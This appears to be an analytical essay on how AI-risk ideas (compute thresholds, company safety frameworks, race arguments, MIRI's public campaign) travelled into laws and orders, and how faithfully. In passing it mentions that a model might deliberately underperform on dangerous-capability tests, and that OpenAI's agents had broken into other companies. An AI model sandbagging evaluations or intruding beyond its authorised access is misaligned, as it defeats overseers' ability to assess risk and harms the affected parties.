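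In an appendix, they discussed which models to cover. One simple approach was to choose an amount of computation, "for example" 10²⁶ operations, which they thought would cost roughly $100 million or more. They added that they did "not have a definite recommendation".

Anderljung and colleagues also explained how a fixed threshold could fail. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and the threshold would no longer cover it. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as governments adjust payments for inflation. They also worried that someone could release a model just under the threshold and another developer could then train it past that level.

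Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their plans to train powerful models, how they protected those models from theft, and what they found when they tested them for dangerous abilities (Federal Register, 2023). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mostly biological sequences. These thresholds applied only until the commerce secretary defined new conditions, which the secretary then had to update regularly.

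The order therefore made computation a reason to examine a model more closely, and the number was provisional. By July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold.

In a January 2024 article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, two of the paper's lead authors called the order an important first step but said it was not enough (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024). It was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The order adopted the proposed reporting and started work on standards, but left out licences and most of the enforcement.

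European negotiators agreed on a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations that December. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than that is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt. Heim and Koessler approve of most of this but noticed a possible misunderstanding. The Act requires officials to consider more efficient hardware when they update the threshold. Better hardware makes computation cheaper, so more developers can reach the threshold, but it does not make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations any more dangerous.

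In 2025, California and New York used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models their laws covered. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, written while California was working out its approach, had warned that any threshold would inevitably become obsolete and that definitions should be quick and easy to update. California asked a state agency to recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to pass them. About two years after the figure was offered as an example in an appendix, it had become a legal definition. The two states adopted it more slowly than the White House had, but kept less of the original caution about the number.

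### Company safety frameworks

The state laws also adopted a second idea, the safety framework, which companies had developed for themselves. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023. In such a framework, a company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability as they grow, and decides in advance which safeguards a model that has it would need. If the safeguards are not ready, the company has to stop until they are.

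The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure accounts for improvements in algorithms, which addresses one of the problems with a fixed threshold. The tests themselves are harder to trust. Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and that small changes in a question can produce very different answers. A company can also choose tests that suit it, and a model might deliberately do badly.

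Anderljung and Korinek's more basic objection was that the companies were deciding for themselves how much risk was unacceptable. They thought governments, outside experts and the people affected ultimately had to be involved in that decision. For the riskiest systems, they wanted a company to have to convince a regulator that its model was safe enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei likewise told the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a replacement for it.

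California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, follows the prototype closely. The largest developers must publish a framework, explain how they test for and address catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow only 72 hours. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation.

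A company can now be punished for breaking a promise in its framework, which was not true in 2023, but it still writes the promises itself. Neither law sets a level of danger at which every developer has to stop, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version without the ban that was much closer to California's law.

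Outside scrutiny is coming more slowly. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the audits start in 2028.

### The cases compared

The scores in the table are the author's judgements. A case gets one point for each part of the fidelity test it matches (central claim, main qualification and direction of action, in that order) and half a point for a partial match. A separate column gives the strength of the evidence that the source caused the action.

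| Idea and uptake | Published | Acted on | Months | Fidelity (author's own score, out of 3) | Reason for the score | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* → US executive order | July 2023 | October 2023 | under 4 | 1 + 1 + ½ = 2½ | Treated the threshold as a provisional filter; adopted reporting but not licences | Moderate: same number, but several groups gave similar advice |
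| *Situational Awareness* → US-China Commission | June 2024 | November 2024 | 5 | ½ + 0 + 1 = 1½ | Kept the government project and the value of a lead; dropped the danger and the plan to spend the lead on safety | Unproven |
| *Superintelligence* → OpenAI | July 2014 | December 2015 | 17 | 1 + ½ + 0 = 1½ | Founders feared the same danger and promised safety, but did not wait for a method of control and added a competitor | Moderate: founders knew the book, but had other motives |
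| Safety frameworks → California's SB 53 | September 2023 | September 2025 | 24 | 1 + ½ + 1 = 2½ | Made frameworks compulsory; companies still set their own limits | Strong: the law requires the same kind of document |
| Safety frameworks → New York's RAISE Act | September 2023 | December 2025 | 27 | 1 + ½ + 1 = 2½ | Same as California | Strong |
| 2013 racing model → US-China Commission | 2013 | November 2024 | at least 130 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | Kept only the assumption that being first matters | Very weak: no sign that the Commission used it |

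These six cases show no clear relationship between how fast an idea spread and how intact it arrived. The three ideas with the best scores took 27, 24 and under 4 months to spread, and the one with the worst score took more than a decade. A rank correlation would be 1 if every slower case were more faithful and −1 if every slower case were less faithful. For all six cases it is about −0.3, so the slower ideas did slightly worse. But there is almost no evidence that the racing model influenced anyone, and without it the correlation is about +0.3, so the slower ideas did slightly better.

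The dates are also debatable. Altman proposed a new lab to Musk ten months after *Superintelligence* appeared, so the figure in that row could reasonably be 10 instead of 17. The choice of source matters even more. The Commission's proposal would score only half a point if judged against *Superintelligence* instead of *Situational Awareness*, because Bostrom did not want a race at all.

### Did the July paper cause the October order?

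The strongest evidence against the idea that speed causes distortion is the case where the idea spread quickly and stayed intact. The order used the same figure as the paper, for the same kind of model, less than four months later. But many people were giving the government similar advice, so the paper may not have been the source.

Several people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, co-wrote the paper. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, GovAI told the White House science office directly that developers should have to report training runs above a threshold. CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed on 20 July 2023 that data centres check the identity of customers who use large amounts of computing power.

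GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* lists testimony to the House and Senate that cited the paper, and meetings with policymakers in Washington. GovAI does not claim there to have caused the order. An organisation that depends on donors has good reason to mention its successes, so the omission is mild evidence that GovAI could not show a direct link.

RAND may have been closer to the drafting. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, citing a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts for the order, especially for the section that contains the threshold (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND researcher had made to the Senate in September 2023 (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

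Cruz was hostile to the order, which he considered a plan to control speech, and a RAND spokesperson described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped. There is therefore good evidence that a group of researchers who favoured computing thresholds influenced the order, but weaker evidence that this one paper did. The months in the table may measure only the time between two products of the same discussion.

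### What else could explain the difference?

Perhaps people keep the parts of an idea that suit them. OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI, so they had little use for advice to wait. Biden's order required companies to share information about models that none of them had yet reported building, so it was easy to accept. SB 53 mostly required large companies to do what they had already promised. This explanation fits every case, but partly because it is easy to find a suitable interest afterward. If Biden had ignored the threshold, someone could have explained that by his wish to keep American companies ahead.

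An idea may also be more likely to arrive intact if it comes with a specific action. A White House lawyer could copy a threshold and a list of things to report, and a legislator could require companies to write a document that some of them had already written. *Superintelligence* offered little that a wealthy person worried about Google could act on right away, so Musk and Altman decided for themselves what to do.

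*Situational Awareness* shows the limit of this explanation. Aschenbrenner proposed a specific action, a government project to build superintelligence, and the Commission recommended something similar without his conditions. On a smaller scale, the 10²⁶ figure was also kept without the suggestion that it should fall automatically. When a proposal is specific, the action seems more likely to survive than the caveats. Caveats are more likely to survive if they are part of the action, as when the order instructed the commerce secretary to keep revising the number.

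Who carries out an idea may matter more than how fast it spreads. If Politico was right, researchers who understood the weaknesses of computing thresholds helped write the section that used them. Anthropic, which had written the first framework, supported SB 53. By contrast, Bostrom did not help found OpenAI, and nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner helped the Commission.

But personal connections do not guarantee that an idea arrives intact. Matheny came from the institute that produced the racing model, yet the chip controls he worked on differed from the collaboration its authors recommended. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that his ties to a think tank did not mean the think tank or its donors dictated his opinions.

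Finally, one person or a small group can act quickly. A president can sign an order and a few founders can start a company, but a legislature needs majorities and usually a governor's signature. This explains the speed of several cases well, but it doesn't explain fidelity well, since the order and OpenAI both came from people who could act alone and their fidelity scores differ by a full point. The Commission only had to recommend a Manhattan Project, not find the money for it or decide how to control the result.

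A policy that one person can set alone can also be reversed by one person. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 Trump signed an order of his own, which uses a test of what a model can do. Companies will share new models with the government, which can have exclusive access for up to 30 days if a model's hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*.

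Testing a model for dangerous abilities measures its danger more directly than counting operations does, and it was the second step that Heim and Koessler recommended. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that Biden had not asked companies to share the models themselves before selling them. But Trump's scheme is voluntary, while Biden's reporting was compulsory. The government returned to part of the original idea after the rule based on it was gone.

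Laws that take longer to pass may not last either. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. Still, a president can revoke an executive order alone on the first day in office, while overriding state laws this way is harder because Congress must agree on a replacement.

### Evidence from outside AI

The best-known study of speed and accuracy, *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), followed news stories through about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter, involving some 3 million people. The stories were shared between 2006 and 2017, and fact-checkers had already judged whether each was true. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so people were responsible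 for the difference.

The false stories were false before anyone shared them, and a retweet copies a message exactly, so their faster spread does not show that speed damages an idea. They may have spread faster because they were more novel and surprising. If warnings about AI spread the same way, the bold version of an argument will reach an official before the careful one. Even if she then acts slowly, she could still act on the bold version because it was the one she heard.

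Research on governments distinguishes more clearly between how fast an idea spreads and how accurately. In *The Politics of Diffusion* (2009), the political scientist Sean Nicholson-Crotty examined 57 policies that spread among American states. Simple policies that attracted public attention spread faster, and he argues that legislators sometimes adopt them without waiting to learn how they worked elsewhere.

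Yet a hurried legislature may copy a text very accurately, because its members have little time to change it. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of them became law. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) found that legislatures with fewer resources tended to copy more of other states' wording.

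Copying a text keeps an idea intact only if the text includes the idea's caveats. Copying also preserves mistakes, and a clause that worked in one state may fail in another. But this evidence is hard to reconcile with a general rule that ideas change more when they spread faster. An idea written as a finished bill can spread quickly with little change, while an argument that each official has to rephrase will probably change however slowly it spreads.

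Some ideas lose their caveats over decades. A commenter on the Convergence Analysis post about how ideas evolve gave Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs as an example. The commenter had criticised Maslow for ignoring people who pursue higher needs before meeting lower ones, then read his paper and found that Maslow had allowed for such people and had called the theory somewhat speculative.

### How to find out

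Six cases are too few to separate the effect of speed from four other explanations, and they aren't all independent, since two have the same source and two end in the same recommendation. They are also famous, and people remember an idea partly because it went wrong in an interesting way. The sample leaves out careful proposals that a ministry quietly adopted and the many that nobody adopted. The person who scored the cases already knew how each one turned out.

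The Convergence Analysis post called for evidence on how often ideas change in harmful ways. A researcher could start by listing every specific recommendation that a fixed set of AI policy groups published between, say, 2016 and 2024. She would choose 200 at random before looking at what happened to them, then search later laws, orders and company policies for signs that each had been taken up. Two people who did not know the dates would score each pair of texts independently, and she would report how often they agreed.

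She would also record how specific each recommendation was, whether its authors helped carry it out, how many people had to approve it, and what the adopter wanted beforehand. She would keep in the data any recommendations that nobody had adopted by the end of the study, because leaving them out would make uptake look faster than it is. Drafts and interviews could help her tell whether an adopter had used the source or reached the same view independently.

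Such a study could find a pattern but could not prove that speed caused it, because people may act quickly on ideas that were simple to begin with. To test whether speed is the cause, researchers could run an experiment in which policy staff read the same paper and each write a one-page recommendation, with half chosen at random to finish in an hour and half in a week. Within each group, half could telephone one of the paper's authors. If 65% of the staff given a week kept the main caveat and 50% of those given an hour did, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

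## Is it better to spread an idea slowly and accurately or quickly and bluntly?

A warning about AI may be useful for only a few years. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was nine years until AGI. A researcher who accepts that estimate and needs ten years to explain her argument properly to enough officials should expect to finish too late. But a short version that reaches the same officials next month may lead them to do the wrong thing.

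### A simple model

Let 1 stand for the good an idea would do if it arrived in time and people acted on it exactly as its author intended. The expected value of a way of spreading it is then roughly

p × r − h,

where p is the chance that the idea arrives in time, r is the share of its intended effect that survives, and h is the expected harm from distorted versions.

Suppose a careful campaign of papers and private meetings has a 40% chance of arriving in time and keeps 90% of the warning's intended effect, while a blunt campaign of interviews and advertisements has a 90% chance of arriving in time and keeps 40%. Before counting any harm, the expected effect of each is 36% of what was intended.

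The choice therefore depends on the harm each campaign might do. Suppose the blunt campaign has a 30% chance of leading somebody powerful to act on a bad misreading, which would do half as much harm as the idea could do good. The expected harm is 0.15, which reduces the campaign's expected value from 0.36 to 0.21. If the careful campaign has only a 5% chance of the same outcome, its expected harm is 0.025, which reduces its expected value from 0.36 to 0.335.

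If less time is left and the careful campaign's chance of arriving in time falls to 0.2, its value is 0.18 − 0.025 = 0.155. The blunt campaign is then better, even though it does six times as much harm.

Nobody can measure these numbers for a real warning, and r is especially hard to estimate because the good an idea does isn't proportional to how much of it people remember. A founder who remembers only three of Bostrom's four conditions may have the opposite of the intended effect. But the model helps show where people disagree. Two people can agree that newspapers garble ideas and still choose differently, because one thinks there is less time or the other thinks the garbled version is more dangerous.

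A blunt sentence can state an author's real view more accurately than a diplomatic one, which might hide it, but the model also makes bluntness look like the opposite of accuracy.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism avoids the press

The Centre for Effective Altruism chose to spread its ideas slowly and accurately. It followed the fidelity model, which ranks channels by how much nuance they carry, and so became sceptical of mass media and preferred conversations, local groups and detailed research. In *Models of Community Building*, the Centre adds that people can be aware of an idea without liking it, and that their opinion of it seems harder to change than their awareness. It therefore concentrated on reaching people already likely to be sympathetic. A movement can lose some of those people through a bad article, because they come away thinking they have heard the idea and rejected it.

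Critics objected that other people will describe a movement that won't describe itself. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, tells of a journalist from *The Economist* who wanted to visit a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool. On a friend's advice, the organisers asked him to stay away, and when he came anyway they turned him away at the door. His article ended with a local hotelier complaining about the noise. (The friend later said that her advice came mostly from her own experience, not from the Centre's policy.)

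Arepo also doubted that a diluted idea is always a bad one. The animal rights movement changed Peter Singer's original argument for animal welfare, and people who merely eat less meat have diluted the veganism he advocated. Arepo thinks both have still been good for animals. If so, r can be quite high even for an idea that its author would barely recognise.

The Centre's policy also had defenders. Oliver Habryka replied that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words. Other people in the discussion described interviews that went well. One commenter proposed, partly as a joke, that effective altruists flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request and then compare the articles, which would have provided better evidence than anyone in the discussion had.

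In terms of the model, Arepo's point is that keeping quiet doesn't remove the harm from distorted versions. If critics and enthusiasts will spread a distorted version whatever the author does, the careful campaign's expected harm might be 0.15 instead of 0.025, which would make the two campaigns level again at 0.21.

The Centre came to accept much of this criticism. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, it admitted that it had invested too little in communications and had "let critics define us". A year later, in *Building sustainable momentum*, it reported that participation in its programmes had grown by 20% to 25%, but that its work on the movement's reputation among outsiders had not yet achieved much. It had planned to have seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had only three. The new policy has therefore hardly been tried. The old policy is also hard to judge, because the collapse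 of FTX caused much of the damage to the movement's reputation and would have done so under any media policy.

Vaughan, who had introduced the fidelity model, later added that some misunderstandings do less harm than others, a point the original article left out. The advice to give to effective charities is close to what most people already believe, and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular problems, so Vaughan supported spreading it widely with less concern for fidelity.

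By that standard, warnings about superintelligence are among the riskier ideas to simplify. Someone who learns only that superintelligence would be enormously powerful may decide to build it, which is a more dangerous mistake than misunderstanding advice about charity and giving to the wrong one.

### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI nevertheless moved towards blunt public advocacy, starting in 2023. It had spent most of its history on technical research, but had concluded that this work, both its own and others', "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". The public was also more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

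MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI. MIRI feared that legislators would weaken a strong proposal into a useless compromise unless they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Friends advised the staff to be more diplomatic. MIRI answered that plenty of organisations already were, and that many of their employees agreed with it in private but said something milder in public. It also thought that audiences notice when someone tries to manage them. Its main reason for being blunt was that it wanted drastic action, which it did not think a mild message could bring about.

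That last reason concerns accuracy as well as speed. An official who hears only that AI carries some risk has no reason to consider a worldwide halt, so MIRI sees the diplomatic version as the distorted one. Still, MIRI planned to leave complications out of its short book for general readers and cover them in a separate online reference, so people who read only the book would miss them.

MIRI was slow to publish even though its message was blunt. In *Communications in Hard Mode*, a new member of its communications team blamed the team's disappointing output over six months on its very high standards for everything it published.

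Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. She thought MIRI should keep more of its focus on research, and that technical evidence for regulators, scientific advisers and AI companies was needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. An outside commenter worried that if MIRI based its whole case on alignment being hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop listening to its other warnings, even if the progress was not real. Another commenter replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong, people *should* trust it less. That is fair to MIRI, but the public might also ignore different warnings from other people as a result.

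### What did the book achieve?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. MIRI (2025) reported that it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that interviews with its authors had millions of views, but that it cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. In an anniversary post, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) add that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

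The campaign may also have attracted donations. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, but more than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These donations don't show whether readers understood the book or acted on it.

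The nearest thing to a measurement of persuasion comes from a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent most of an hour answering objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Asked how likely human extinction or something similarly bad would be if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, the median respondent answered 40% to 60% before and 60% to 80% after.

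Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers.

The event is some evidence that a direct argument can persuade newcomers quickly, but these people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study. Attendees answered the second survey straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. A larger problem for judging the strategy is that the survey did not test whether they could repeat the argument or ask what they thought governments should do. Someone who left with an estimate of 70% might support a worldwide halt or an American race to get there first.

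It is even harder to credit the book for general public opinion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. But by then OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, and the heads of AI companies were issuing their own warnings.

MIRI's next campaign, a video advertisement launched in November 2026 and intended partly for cinemas, was blunter still. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor gave any reason to think it would kill people. Viewers already agree that extinction is bad, so they need to be told why superintelligence would cause it. rcc also guessed that many would confuse "superintelligence" with Trump's new name for AI. Another user thought the advertisement was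 fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea.

### Safeguards

An author who wants to spread a warning quickly can still try to reduce the harm, for example by attaching a concrete action to it, since fear alone may not lead to anything useful. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on climate change in which people read messages from imagined inhabitants of 2050. The messages increased readers' empathy with people living then, but had no detectable effect on readers' donations or support for climate policy.

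Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had more success when they had people work with an AI to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with an ordinary short description, the stories made two distant risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But making a danger vivid evidently does not guarantee support for a remedy, because the stories shifted attitudes to policy by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity and only 0.16 for science funding.

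Neither experiment tested whether naming an action keeps a message intact. The best evidence for that is still Biden's executive order, which copied both a specific threshold and the need to keep revising it. MIRI has also proposed specific actions. It published a draft treaty with its book and asked governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI projects if they later decide to. The off switch is easier to adopt because an official can support it without accepting that everyone will otherwise die, but a government could also build it and never use it.

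Authors can name the misreading they fear, but Bostrom did this in his preface with little apparent success. In the forecasting experiment by Graeber and colleagues, a reminder to mention reliability did help, but people saw it while recording their retelling. An official is probably more likely to repeat a caveat from the one-page summary she is copying from than from a preface she read last year.

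The network experiment by Neu and colleagues directly supports reaching an adopter by several independent routes. But its participants had no reason to prefer one version over another, so extra routes should help a forgetful official more than one who prefers a particular version.

Staying involved after someone adopts an idea has had mixed results. It apparently helped with the executive order, but a seat on OpenAI's board turned out to carry little power. Involvement seems to help most while the rules are still being written. But an adviser who stays also lends her reputation to whatever the project becomes.

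Correcting a claim publicly takes little effort, and both METR and "AI 2027" have tried it, but nobody has measured how many of the people who saw the original claims also saw the corrections. A related idea from the discussion of Arepo's post is to answer journalists' questions publicly and in writing, so that anyone can check a quotation against the full answer. Habryka, who is wary of interviews, preferred this to them and said journalists had quoted his public posts fairly.

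The last option is to withhold the idea. All the other safeguards help people understand a warning correctly, so they offer little protection against a reader who understands it and builds what it warns about anyway. Withholding the idea might stop that reader, but only if nobody else publishes it, and it also keeps the warning from everyone who would have used it well.

### Would they have changed the decisions of 2015 and 2024?

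Most of these safeguards happened to be in place when Musk and Altman planned OpenAI. They had heard the argument from several people, including Bostrom and the head of MIRI, and safety research and regulation were concrete alternatives. The anonymous message that challenged Musk about OpenAI came only after the launch. An earlier message might have had a better chance of stopping them, but the founders' narrow reply suggests that they would have gone ahead.

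The founders lacked a safer way to deal with Google. A detailed proposal to give DeepMind's oversight committee real power over how Google used AI would have addressed Altman's stated worry without adding a competitor. It probably would not have stopped Altman, since Google might have refused and he wanted to build AGI anyway, but Musk might have decided not to fund him.

Withholding *Superintelligence* would have come too late, because Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before the book appeared. Yudkowsky and his institute would have had to keep quiet several years earlier, before the Singularity Summit brought Hassabis and Thiel together. This might have delayed both companies, but it would also have delayed most of the research on controlling what they build.

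The US-China Commission's 2024 decision looks easier to improve. Within two weeks of Aschenbrenner's essay, *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) noted that MIRI's Rob Bensinger had argued against the essay's case for an American race, but there is no sign that the commissioners read him. Their report's mistakes about OpenAI and its products suggest that few people who knew the subject had checked it, so a second or third informed source could have made a difference. If a safety researcher had helped draft the recommendation, it might have made the money conditional on a plan for controlling the system.

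That would have brought the proposal closer to Aschenbrenner's, though not to Bostrom's. The Commission's subject is competition with China, and at least one of its members already believed that China was racing. Better information might have persuaded the Commission to recommend a more careful race, but it would have needed a different reason to recommend against racing at all. It might still have made its recommendation if Aschenbrenner had said nothing, since Altman had reportedly been telling intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" seven years earlier.
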